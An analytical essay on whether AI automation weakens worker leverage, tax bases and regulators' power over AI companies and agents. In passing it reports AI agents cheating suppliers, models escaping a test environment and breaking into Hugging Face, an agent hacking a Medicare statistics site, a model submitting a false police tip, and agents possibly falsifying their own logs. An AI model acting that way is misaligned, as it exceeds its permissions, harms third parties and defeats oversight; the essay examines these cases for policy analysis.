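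A secret is easier to keep when fewer people know it. Suppose each person who knows about the brakes has an independent 5% chance of reporting the problem. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 87% if forty people know and about 10% if two do. These figures are only illustrative, because the 5% is invented and people in the same company influence one another.

Agents might report wrongdoing too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm. A fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to drop the matter, but Claude persisted and coached an employee on how to blow the whistle. However, some of the agents in Andon Labs' simulated year of trading readily cheated their suppliers.

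An owner could therefore choose a model that refuses less often. Copies of the same model are also likely to react in the same way, so forty copies would provide much less protection than forty people who decide independently. When a model does refuse, its developer has probably trained it to, so some of the power a company's staff used to hold would pass to a few AI developers and to anyone who can put pressure on them.

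Those developers' employees have already tried to set limits. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place.

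AI employees' efforts to restrain their companies can fail. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a personal and one-sided account, describes an attempt to stop the company's military deal, including a 25-page proposal with contract language. The writer eventually left. Brookings' *Researchers united* points out that company leaders control the budgets for training models, and that when people resign, others take their places, often with similar ideas. It argues that employees would have much more influence if they organised. Google DeepMind's UK staff have since voted to form a union, a first for a leading AI company, according to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*.

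### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest public attempt by AI workers to influence their industry was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. It warned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this work. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and the total later passed 1,300.

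On its first day, the open letter had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Of all the signatories, 267 were anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes an estimate that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. They included some of the hardest people to replace, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

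The letter is a mild case of labour checking capital. Nobody threatened to stop work, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The staff were therefore asking for something their employers also said they wanted, which is much easier than forcing an employer to give something up.

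The letter seems to have had some effect. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, partly in response. But OpenAI had another strong reason to do so, because shortly before the letter it had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much the letter influenced them.

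Companies listen to these employees because they need them. Obsolete calls them an irreplaceable part of training better models, which is why some can command billion-dollar pay packages. But their job is to build systems that could replace them, and if they succeed, they'll lose their leverage before other workers do.

Some signatories say this is already happening. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training Anthropic's models, wrote that models do more of the team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, no longer writes code and instead gives Claude high-level instructions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June. In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", according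 to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of researchers' remaining leverage, because the people who choose the experiments and judge the results may still be a bottleneck. A better test is whether a company could train its next model if its researchers stopped work. If it could, a protest letter from them will carry little weight. Their influence may fade even before then if the company needs only a few dozen researchers and can choose people who agree with its plans.

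### Disruption and political rights

Workers have also used their power outside the workplace, to win the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained why elites gave way. When poor people were organised enough to threaten a revolution, the rich could promise to share more of their wealth, but nothing would make them keep that promise once the threat passed. Giving poor people the vote made the promise believable, because it gave poor people lasting control over taxes and spending. In Britain, for example, riots came shortly before the Reform Act of 1832, the first of several laws that widened the vote.

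In this theory, elites would at first still have a reason to grant political rights if automation gradually made mass protest rarer. If workers can threaten a revolution at any time, elites can keep buying them off without giving up power. But when the threat is serious and rare, elites have to extend the vote, because workers can't rely on today's concessions to last. Elites would lose their reason to grant political rights only if protest could no longer do much damage.

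In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the threat is revolution, which depends on numbers and organisation as well as on labour. People without jobs can still protest in large numbers. But they can't call a general strike, which is one of the safest ways to cause disruption, and they don't meet in workplaces like the factories and docks that used to bring strike organisers together. Rulers also needed soldiers to fire on crowds, and the soldiers could refuse. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove that possibility, just as replacing a dispatcher with an agent removes someone who might report faulty brakes.

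AI may give people more reason to protest while making them less able to. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the system "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status, which a basic income would not replace. The survey can't show whether fear of AI makes people pessimistic or pessimistic people are more likely to fear AI.

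Acemoglu and Robinson's argument is mainly about how people without the vote win it. Most people in rich democracies already have the vote, and they don't need to win it again each time their bargaining position weakens. A government that wanted to ignore them would have to rig elections or make them meaningless, which is harder than refusing people a right they don't yet have.

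## Tax revenue: whether governments would still depend on citizens

A government that no longer feared strikes would still need money. Most rich countries raise it largely by taxing what people earn and buy, which gives governments a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work. If agents and machines did most of the work, the money would have to come from their owners. Some people worry that governments couldn't collect it, while others worry that governments able to collect it would have little reason to care what citizens want.

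### Why rulers bargain with taxpayers

Taxes are much easier to collect when the people who owe them cooperate. In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) argue that rulers who need revenue may gain by bargaining with taxpayers, who pay more willingly in return for policies they prefer. They had in mind the rise of parliaments in Western Europe.

In Bates and Lien's model, taxpayers can get better terms from a ruler the more easily they can move what they own. A king can tax a farmer after every harvest because the farmer can't move the land. But a merchant can sail to another port, so the king has to offer something in return for taxes, such as a say in which wars to fight.

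But the king makes his concession to the merchant, and not necessarily to anyone else. Likewise, a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have to bargain with their owners, who could threaten to leave, rather than with the public. The fiscal argument therefore explains why taxpayers get a say, but not why everyone else does. The threat of unrest, which Acemoglu and Robinson emphasize, better explains why the poor got the vote.

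### The intelligence curse

A rentier state is funded mainly by income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, such as oil revenue. Its government needs some engineers and a working port, but it can be rich while most of its people are poor. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

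Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this idea to AI and called it the intelligence curse. They argue that governments build schools, and companies pay good wages, largely because skilled people bring in money. If AI does the work more cheaply, that return disappears. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but the government would have less reason to pay for the school. Kulveit and colleagues expect political rights to weaken for the same reason.

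Drago and Laine think that AI could be worse than oil in this respect. An oil state still needs human officials and soldiers, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. Neither would be true of a state that ran on AI. They would conclude that the curse was taking hold if taxes on AI companies elsewhere reached a share of government revenue like oil's, which is about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the average rich country, company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in 2022.

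The analogy with oil states is weaker on ownership. Most oil states own the oil in the ground and can sell it without asking anyone. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a government has to tax those companies, which can hire lobbyists or move. A state that took over its AI industry would look much more like an oil state.

### What oil has done to governments

Some oil states treat their citizens much better than others. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, write that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, it fell only from 263 to 109. Autocrats ruled both countries, but Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during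 an armed rebellion and had to win people over, which may explain some of the difference. Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes may still spend generously on them for fear of a rebellion.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, provides the best-known statistical support for the resource curse. It compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy off opponents and pay for larger security forces.

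Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no such link. They mainly objected that oil states differ from other countries in many lasting ways, some of which might explain both their dependence on oil and their lack of democracy. For example, a country with a long history of absolute rule might have developed few industries besides oil. They therefore looked at how each country changed as its own dependence on resources rose or fell, which removes the effect of anything that stays constant in that country. The published version (2011) adds that earlier studies covered too few years to separate cause from coincidence. Haber and Menaldo's data run from 1800 to 2006.

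In a reply, Andersen and Ross defend the finding that oil makes authoritarian countries less likely to become democracies. They argue that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and began to keep far more of the profit, so researchers can miss it in two centuries of data. If they are right, an AI industry would create a similar problem only where the government took much of its profit.

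This dispute is mostly about whether oil helps dictators stay in power. The evidence is more reassuring for countries that already hold free elections. Sudden rises in export prices are a useful test, because few countries control the world price of what they sell. These windfalls seem to have little effect on politics in democracies, but they do affect unstable autocracies such as Nigeria. Drago and Laine themselves cite research in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

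Norway is the usual example. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for more than sixty years before it found oil. It saved much of the oil revenue in a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

Established democracies don't seem to behave like states that found oil before they had elections. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, largely taxes on a working population. No democracy has yet had a government that could do without its citizens' work altogether, so we don't know how such a government would behave.

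### What a smaller labour share does to German tax revenue

The main taxes can be written as

revenue = (labour tax rate × labour income) + (capital tax rate × capital income) + (consumption tax rate × private consumption)

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for every EU country in 2023. In Germany, employees received about €57.90 of every €100 that the economy produced, and the government took 36.0% of that income in taxes and social contributions. The other €42.10 counted as capital income and was taxed at 18.5%. Private consumption was €80.90 and was taxed at 17.6%.

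Now suppose the labour share halves, for whatever reason, and nothing else changes.

| Per €100 produced | Labour taxes | Capital taxes | Consumption taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany in 2023 | €20.84 | €7.79 | €14.24 | €42.87 |
| Labour share halves, same rates | €10.42 | €13.14 | €14.24 | €37.80 |
| Labour share halves, capital rate rises to 25.6% | €10.42 | €18.21 | €14.24 | €42.87 |

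The gap is about €5 per €100. Filling it would take a capital tax rate of 25.6%, well below the 36% that workers already pay. Filling it from wages would take a labour tax rate of 53.5%, even if nobody worked less as a result. If labour income disappeared, a capital tax rate of 28.6% would keep total revenue the same.

These rates are modest, but they assume that the government can tax all capital income and that people go on spending as before. Owners of AI companies might instead reinvest most of their profits. If private consumption fell by a quarter, the capital tax would have to rise to 30.6% to make up for the lost consumption tax. Even if these taxes raised enough, workers' wages would supply only about a quarter of this revenue, compared with nearly half now.

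### Why growth may not balance the budget

Bastani and colleagues also modelled a much smaller change across the EU, in which machines take over another 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks. The economy grows by about 12%. Wages rise by only 2.8%, while capital income, which EU countries tax at roughly half the rate of labour, rises by 23%. Tax revenue grows, but more slowly than the economy.

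The effect on the budget depends on how much governments spend and who owns the new machines. The next table shows the change in the deficit before interest payments, in percentage points of GDP.

| Who owns the added capital | Public services grow with demand | Public services stay the same size |
|---|---|---|
| EU residents | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners, who pay capital tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
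| Foreigners, who pay capital tax where the machines are | +0.8 | +0.2 |

If the owners were domestic, public services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Automating public services faster wouldn't help in most countries, because it would make the services cheaper but also move more income from workers to capital.

These estimates are scenarios rather than forecasts. They assume that everyone who loses a task finds other work, and unemployment would make the budget worse. They also assume that pensions and other cash benefits stay at a constant share of the economy. If benefits rose only with prices or wages, as many do, they would grow by at most 2.8%, and the saving would more than cover the extra deficit in the top row for the case where public services grow with demand. Governments could then balance their budgets without announcing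 cuts, but pensioners would receive a smaller share of the economy as it grew.

### Profits out of reach, or too easy to reach

The foreign-ownership rows in the table show how much tax revenue depends on which country taxes AI profits. A multinational can transfer a model's legal ownership to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other branches pay to use it. Suppose a German branch earns €100 million and pays €90 million of it to that subsidiary. At the 25.6% rate from the earlier example, Germany would collect €2.56 million instead of €25.6 million.

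Raising tax rates is a poor answer to this. If Germany could tax only half of all capital income after the labour share halved, it would need a capital tax of 51% to keep its revenue steady, which would give companies an even stronger reason to move their profits. A country that wants to host AI companies, as Argentina does, also has a reason to set lower rates than its neighbours, which may then have to cut theirs.

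Some AI capital is harder to move. A data centre, like an oil well, stays where it is once built, although its owner can make several governments compete for it before construction. The profits from a model are much easier to move than the data centre that runs it.

A government that could easily tax AI capital could pay for everything without its citizens' work, and might stop listening to them. An international agreement that stopped companies from shifting profits would protect public budgets, but it would also make governments less dependent on their citizens.

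Irwin and colleagues point out that most leading AI companies and the most advanced chips are in a few rich countries, especially the United States and China. The governments of these countries are the most likely to become rentier states. Many other governments could be left trying to tax citizens who earn little and foreign companies they can't reach. They would still need their citizens, but might be unable to pay for schools or pensions.

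The danger from an inability to tax seems more immediate, since companies already shift profits and no government yet lives mainly on AI.

### Taxing spending first and AI capital later

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend different taxes for different stages of automation. While people still do most of the consuming, governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes. A permanent 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, because wages and existing wealth both buy a fifth less. A consumption tax reaches people who live on their investments, and it doesn't penalise saving.

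They would also tax rents, which are profits above what investors need to make a project worthwhile. A company that controls a dataset nobody else can copy might earn such profits, and taxing them wouldn't discourage useful investment. But rents are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

Consumption taxes fail if AI systems absorb most of the economy's output without buying anything for people. For this later stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI that owns all the capital, and they compare taxing it to harvesting a growing tree. If people value consumption next year 4% less than consumption now, the best tax in their simplest model takes about 4% of the AI's capital each year.

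Suppose capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax. With a 4% tax it grows by about 15%, and with a 10% tax by 8%. The higher tax raises two and a half times as much in the first year, but within about 15 years the lower one raises more. The best tax rate depends heavily on people's preferences. If they care more about keeping consumption steady over time, it is about 11% at the same rate of growth.

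This calculation gives the amount to tax, but not a way to make the AI pay it. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government acts for its people and can tax the owner of all the capital in the economy. The intelligence curse puts both assumptions in doubt. Corporate taxes are a legal starting point, since governments already use them to tax entities that aren't human. But companies can now deduct so many costs that some investments in effect receive a subsidy.

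Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is more hopeful about reform. Governments created the welfare state, modern income tax and value-added tax in response to earlier economic changes, though sometimes late. But they did so while they still needed citizens as workers, which is a reason to act before that need disappears.

The effect of a capital tax on inequality also depends on how the government spends the revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that the tax reduces inequality in the short run if the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. It reduces inequality less if the revenue subsidises work, and increases inequality if the revenue subsidises AI.

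### Token taxes

Developers usually charge for the use of a language model by the token, a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads or writes. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on these charges. At a rate of 10%, a developer that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax even if the model ran elsewhere, so Greece could tax the use of an American model without having an AI company of its own.

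The cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's token count against its own records. If that check failed, the tax office would charge an average amount for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues accept that only these inspections would work today. A developer can miscount tokens, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning. A firm that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines might avoid the tax altogether.

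The proposal also exempts businesses that buy AI services, because taxing them would discourage investment. The delivery company would pay no token tax on the agents that replaced its dispatchers, and it would no longer pay payroll taxes for those dispatchers. Its customers would still pay consumption tax on their parcels. A token tax on consumers could raise useful revenue, but it wouldn't directly replace the taxes lost when a company automates.

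Falling prices are another difficulty for the proposed tax. Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a steadier measure of the work AI replaces than computing operations, because a more efficient model can write the same text with half the computing. But the tax is a percentage of the price, so if competition halves the price of a token, the tax on the same work also halves.

Foreign governments may also object. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries such as the EU could resist this pressure better than one country alone. Developers might still pass the cost of a tax on to customers, and some people could no longer afford the service.

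### Public funds that own shares

A government could own part of the AI industry instead of only taxing it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal for equity taxes, which would give the public a stake in companies that build generative AI. Korinek and Lockwood also favour public investment funds. The shares would gain little value if AI stalled, but a great deal if it transformed the economy, which is when revenue from taxes on wages would collapse.

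*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public fund that would pay part of its returns to every citizen. Companies that received large research grants, public computing power or government contracts would give the fund 1% to 5% of their equity. The fund would also receive some of the money from a new tax on automation. Alaska already pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil money.

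Stakes of this size wouldn't replace many wages. Suppose the qualifying companies were worth $10 trillion and the American government held 3% of them in a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year. Every American would get about $35 a year. The fund's holdings would have to rise enormously in value, or it would have to own far more, before anyone could live on the payments.

A more basic problem with the accompanying tax is that the tax office must measure how much value people and machines each contribute to a task. At the delivery company, an agent plans the route and a courier drives it. The parcel doesn't arrive without both, so any division of the credit is partly arbitrary. Syed and colleagues propose statistical methods for dividing it, but they haven't tested the system on a real economy.

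A successful fund could even bring the intelligence curse closer, because a government that lived on the fund's dividends would have as little need for taxpayers as an oil state does. Giving the shares directly to citizens, which Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital, would reduce this danger. The government would then have to tax citizens' dividends, and citizens would have their own money to support a party or newspaper that opposed it. But they would depend on the courts to protect their shares.

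## Regulation: whether governments can enforce rules on agents in markets

Besides taxing companies, governments limit how long couriers may drive, ban fraud and restrict who may see medical records. These rules are a check on the owners of capital only if someone can enforce them.

### What a regulator needs

To enforce a rule on a business, a regulator has to identify the business, see what it did, reach its assets and be able to stop it. If the regulator does one of these badly, enforcement can fail even if it does the others well. In an example with invented figures, the delivery company's dispatching agent gives couriers illegally long shifts, which earns the owners an extra $50,000 a year, and the fine is $200,000. If the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing, a 90% chance of tracing the shifts to the company and a 90% chance of collecting the fine, the expected penalty is $81,000,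 and the owners are better off obeying. If the chance of tracing the shifts falls to 10%, the expected penalty is $9,000, and they are better off cheating.

Agents make it harder to identify who is behind a business. The couriers know who employs them, but a shop that buys a route plan online may not know whether the seller is a person, a company's agent or one of many copies of an agent that nobody manages any more. A company that uses agents under its own name is still as easy to find as before.

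Agents could make a company's conduct much easier to see, because software can log every message they send, while a manager who orders an illegal shift by telephone leaves little trace. But the company holds the log, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their own records. Regulators also know little about how developers build the models. An inspector can judge a car by testing the finished product, but Hadfield and Koh argue that judging a large AI model also requires access to its training data and methods, which developers keep secret. Governments can't easily train a copy to study because of the cost, and smaller models that anyone can download behave differently. Even a developer required to give regulators access could manipulate what it showed them, much as banks tend to game regulators' stress tests.

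Governments can seize assets as easily as before when a solvent company owns the agent, but they have a much harder time when the money is in a crypto wallet that only the agent controls.

Stopping an agent can be easy if its developer hosts the model, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A developer can cut off every copy that it hosts, which no government could do to a human workforce. Because most agent products run on a few families of models, an order to one developer could reach thousands of businesses. A regulator would hesitate to give that order, though, because it would also halt businesses that had done nothing wrong.

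### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

Two incidents in 2026 show how long an agent's misconduct can go unnoticed. One involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one government institute, the agent hacked into a website of Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data.

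| What had to happen | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its own records | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then e-mailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

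The other incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where a spam filter had caught it, which spared detectives a false lead but also kept them from noticing the incident.

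Neither agency noticed anything, so both relied on the company to check its logs and admit what it found. Nobody would have sent the e-mail for an agent with no owner. These are only the cases that companies found and disclosed, so they can't show how long detection usually takes.

The harm was small in both cases, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach "minor". But delays like these could matter a great deal if an agent kept repeating an offence. An agent that sent one fraudulent invoice a minute would send about 120,000 in the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's e-mail.

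Australia plans a regulator with power to fine AI companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent checks of their models and tell the government quickly about incidents. A duty to report could shorten the 29 days that OpenAI took to tell Services Australia, but not the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach or the time officials took to read their e-mail.

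By November it was also still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A government review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence, which a developer would commit if its model did harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would have to examine the company's precautions, which is much easier than proving that somebody there intended a break-in.

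### Why governments yield to business

The Australian standards would apply to every leading AI company that wants to operate in the country, so the government's leverage is access to its market. It may be less willing to use that leverage if it badly wants the companies' investment.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this dependence in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private owners decide whether to build a factory or hire workers. A government can forbid them to do things but can't order them to invest, so it has to offer them reasons to. If they hold back, people lose their jobs and politicians lose elections. Officials therefore give business much of what it wants, even when nobody lobbies, bribes or threatens them and the owners don't coordinate.

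Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested this argument with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They found that a government can tax owners heavily without discouraging investment if it taxes only the profits they spend on themselves. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can earn 10% by investing it. With a 50% tax on spent profits, the owner can spend $50 now, or invest the $100, receive $110 next year and spend $55. Waiting still brings 10% more, as it would without the tax.

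The result changes when owners expect the tax to rise. If the rate is 20% this year and an owner expects 50% next year, the owner can spend $80 now or invest and have $55 to spend later, so the owner stops investing. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore thought Lindblom's kind of argument was wrong about policies already in place but right about times when owners expect a new one. A government that wants to redistribute may suffer a slump before its policy has any effect.

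Their reply helps regulators less than it helps tax collectors. A rule that delays a model's release or requires expensive tests lowers the return on the investment itself, and no tax deduction automatically offsets that loss. AI also lengthens the dangerous period, because agents can move quickly while laws take about as long to pass as before. Australia announced its plans in November 2026 for legislation in 2027. In the meantime, a company could move its agents' work to foreign servers in an afternoon and choose another country for its next data centre.

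But Lindblom's businesses were powerful largely because they employed people. If a delivery company with forty couriers threatens to leave a city, the mayor has to consider forty lost jobs. If the company has no staff, the mayor may worry only about late parcels and lost taxes. AI companies would have a different kind of power over a country that relied on their agents to run its hospitals, because withdrawing the service could do more damage than closing a factory. Fast-moving AI capital therefore strengthens Lindblom's argument most in countries that depend on foreign AI or compete to host it, and weakens it wherever the investment brings few jobs.

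### Votes against data centres and a ruling against Anthropic

Data centres bring a lot of investment but need few permanent staff, and American voters have been willing to reject them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 ballot measures in 10 states on 3 November, most of which went against the industry. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In Australia, the Medicare breach has intensified scrutiny of data-centre approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

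These votes against data centres are good evidence that governments don't always have to give investors what they want. They are weaker evidence about national policy, because a town may lose little by rejecting a data centre, and the developer can try the next town. If every town refused, both the industry and any national government counting on the investment would have a real problem.

The AI industry's campaign spending also achieved little in the congressional elections held the same day. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour AI safety did well. It also concludes that AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. So the industry's candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Transformer, strong AI laws have become much more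 likely, but President Trump would still have to sign them.

The clearest case of a government overpowering an AI company is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel label under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

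The ruling is strong evidence that a state can still punish one of the world's leading AI companies, even one whose products it wants. But state power is different from democratic control, and a government can use its power over capital for purposes that most of the public never chose. In this case, officials applied the label without a vote in Congress, and they used it against a company that had tried to limit what the state could do to its own citizens.

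### Registering agents

Most proposals for governing agents begin with identity. Governments created legal identities for people and companies, but nothing comparable exists for AI agents. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the Qin dynasty in ancient China, which imposed surnames on its people so that it could tax and conscript them. In Athens, a man had to register in his father's village before he could own land or go to court. American companies have to register with a state to sue or be sued there.

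*Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), describes how an agent could prove its identity. Each agent would have a digital identifier and a set of credentials, signed statements that other software can check. Suppose the delivery company registers its purchasing agent. The registry signs a credential naming the company as responsible, and an insurer signs another that covers the agent's orders up to $5,000. When the agent orders brake pads, the wholesaler's software checks both signatures before the order ships. If the agent cheats a supplier, the registry can revoke its credential, and other wholesalers will then refuse its orders.

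Tomašev and colleagues add that governments could make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure should need a licence, as doctors do. Governments could also require agents to trade only on approved platforms, where a regulator could watch them.

An identifier doesn't necessarily reveal an owner. A program can instantly generate some of the identifiers that Tomašev and colleagues describe for itself, without a registry. This kind proves that the same agent signed two messages, but not who is behind the agent. An agent with a bad record could replace its identifier with a clean one. To stop one person from posing as thousands, some systems require proof that a unique human controls each account, for example by scanning their iris. But people can rent out their accounts, and an honest company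 may have good reasons to run a thousand agents.

An agent has a reason to behave well if it knows its record of past behaviour will follow it, but Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach of contract should exclude it for ever. They also note that perfect records could send all the business to a few agents with long histories, and that agents might buy good records from one another. They cite a theoretical result that if traders can tamper with their records, cooperation always breaks down among those who stay in the market for a very long time, though it can sometimes survive among those who stay for a moderate time. Software that never retires looks more like the traders who stay for a very long time.

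Putting a company's name on a register also doesn't make the company liable for everything its agent does. The law seldom holds people responsible for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent, and a principal is normally liable only for what an agent had, or seemed to have, authority to do. An owner who told an agent to make $1 million could argue that nobody foresaw or authorised the fraud it committed along the way. Hadfield and Koh therefore think registration may need to be paired with new liability rules. When several agents cause harm together, Tomašev and colleagues would treat the group as one accountable entity, as the law already treats a company.

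Registration would have helped little in the Medicare case, because Services Australia didn't know about the break-in and an agent that hacks into a server is unlikely to present its credentials. Registration might have helped more in Philadelphia, where the police could have set their form to reject any tip that came from an agent or lacked proof of a human sender.

### The sandbox economy

Tomašev and colleagues also propose a way to limit the damage when agents misbehave. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and they classify such economies by how they arose and how separate they are from the human economy. The examples in this table are illustrations.

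| | Largely closed to the human economy | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Arose without a plan | Agents swap tokens that no shop or bank accepts | Agents buy and sell in ordinary markets |
| Someone designed it | A sealed test market | A supervised trial with real customers, such as Delaware's |

They expect an unplanned and open agent economy unless somebody prevents it. In practice, agents would take part in the existing economy without a sandbox.

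They want some separation mainly because of speed. According to Hadfield and Koh, automated trading programs probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off share prices within fifteen minutes. Agents that handle wages, rents and deliveries could spread a similar failure much further.

One way to separate the two economies is to give agents their own currency and control how they exchange it for ordinary money. Suppose the delivery company's agents pay other agents in credits, and the exchange converts no more than $10,000 of any trader's credits a day without human approval. If a faulty pricing agent gave one trader $2 million in credits overnight, only $10,000 could leave the sandbox before a person had to approve more. The market's operator could then freeze the remaining credits and reverse the payments.

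Since people can't follow thousands of payments a second, Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. AI overseers would monitor the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag anything suspicious. Other automated systems would examine the flagged cases, and could temporarily freeze an account while they gathered evidence. Human experts would handle only the hardest or most serious cases. The scheme depends on records that nobody can alter, so that investigators can work out afterwards what went wrong.

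The automated levels of oversight would make many of the decisions, because even an accurate overseer can raise mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose a market handles 10 million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. An overseer that catches 99 of those and wrongly flags one honest payment in a thousand will produce about 10,100 alerts a day, and only about 1% of them will be real. No team of experts could study them all, so software would decide which businesses lost access to their money, and most of those businesses could be innocent. Overseers can also have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor, and a trick that fools one overseer could fool every copy of it.

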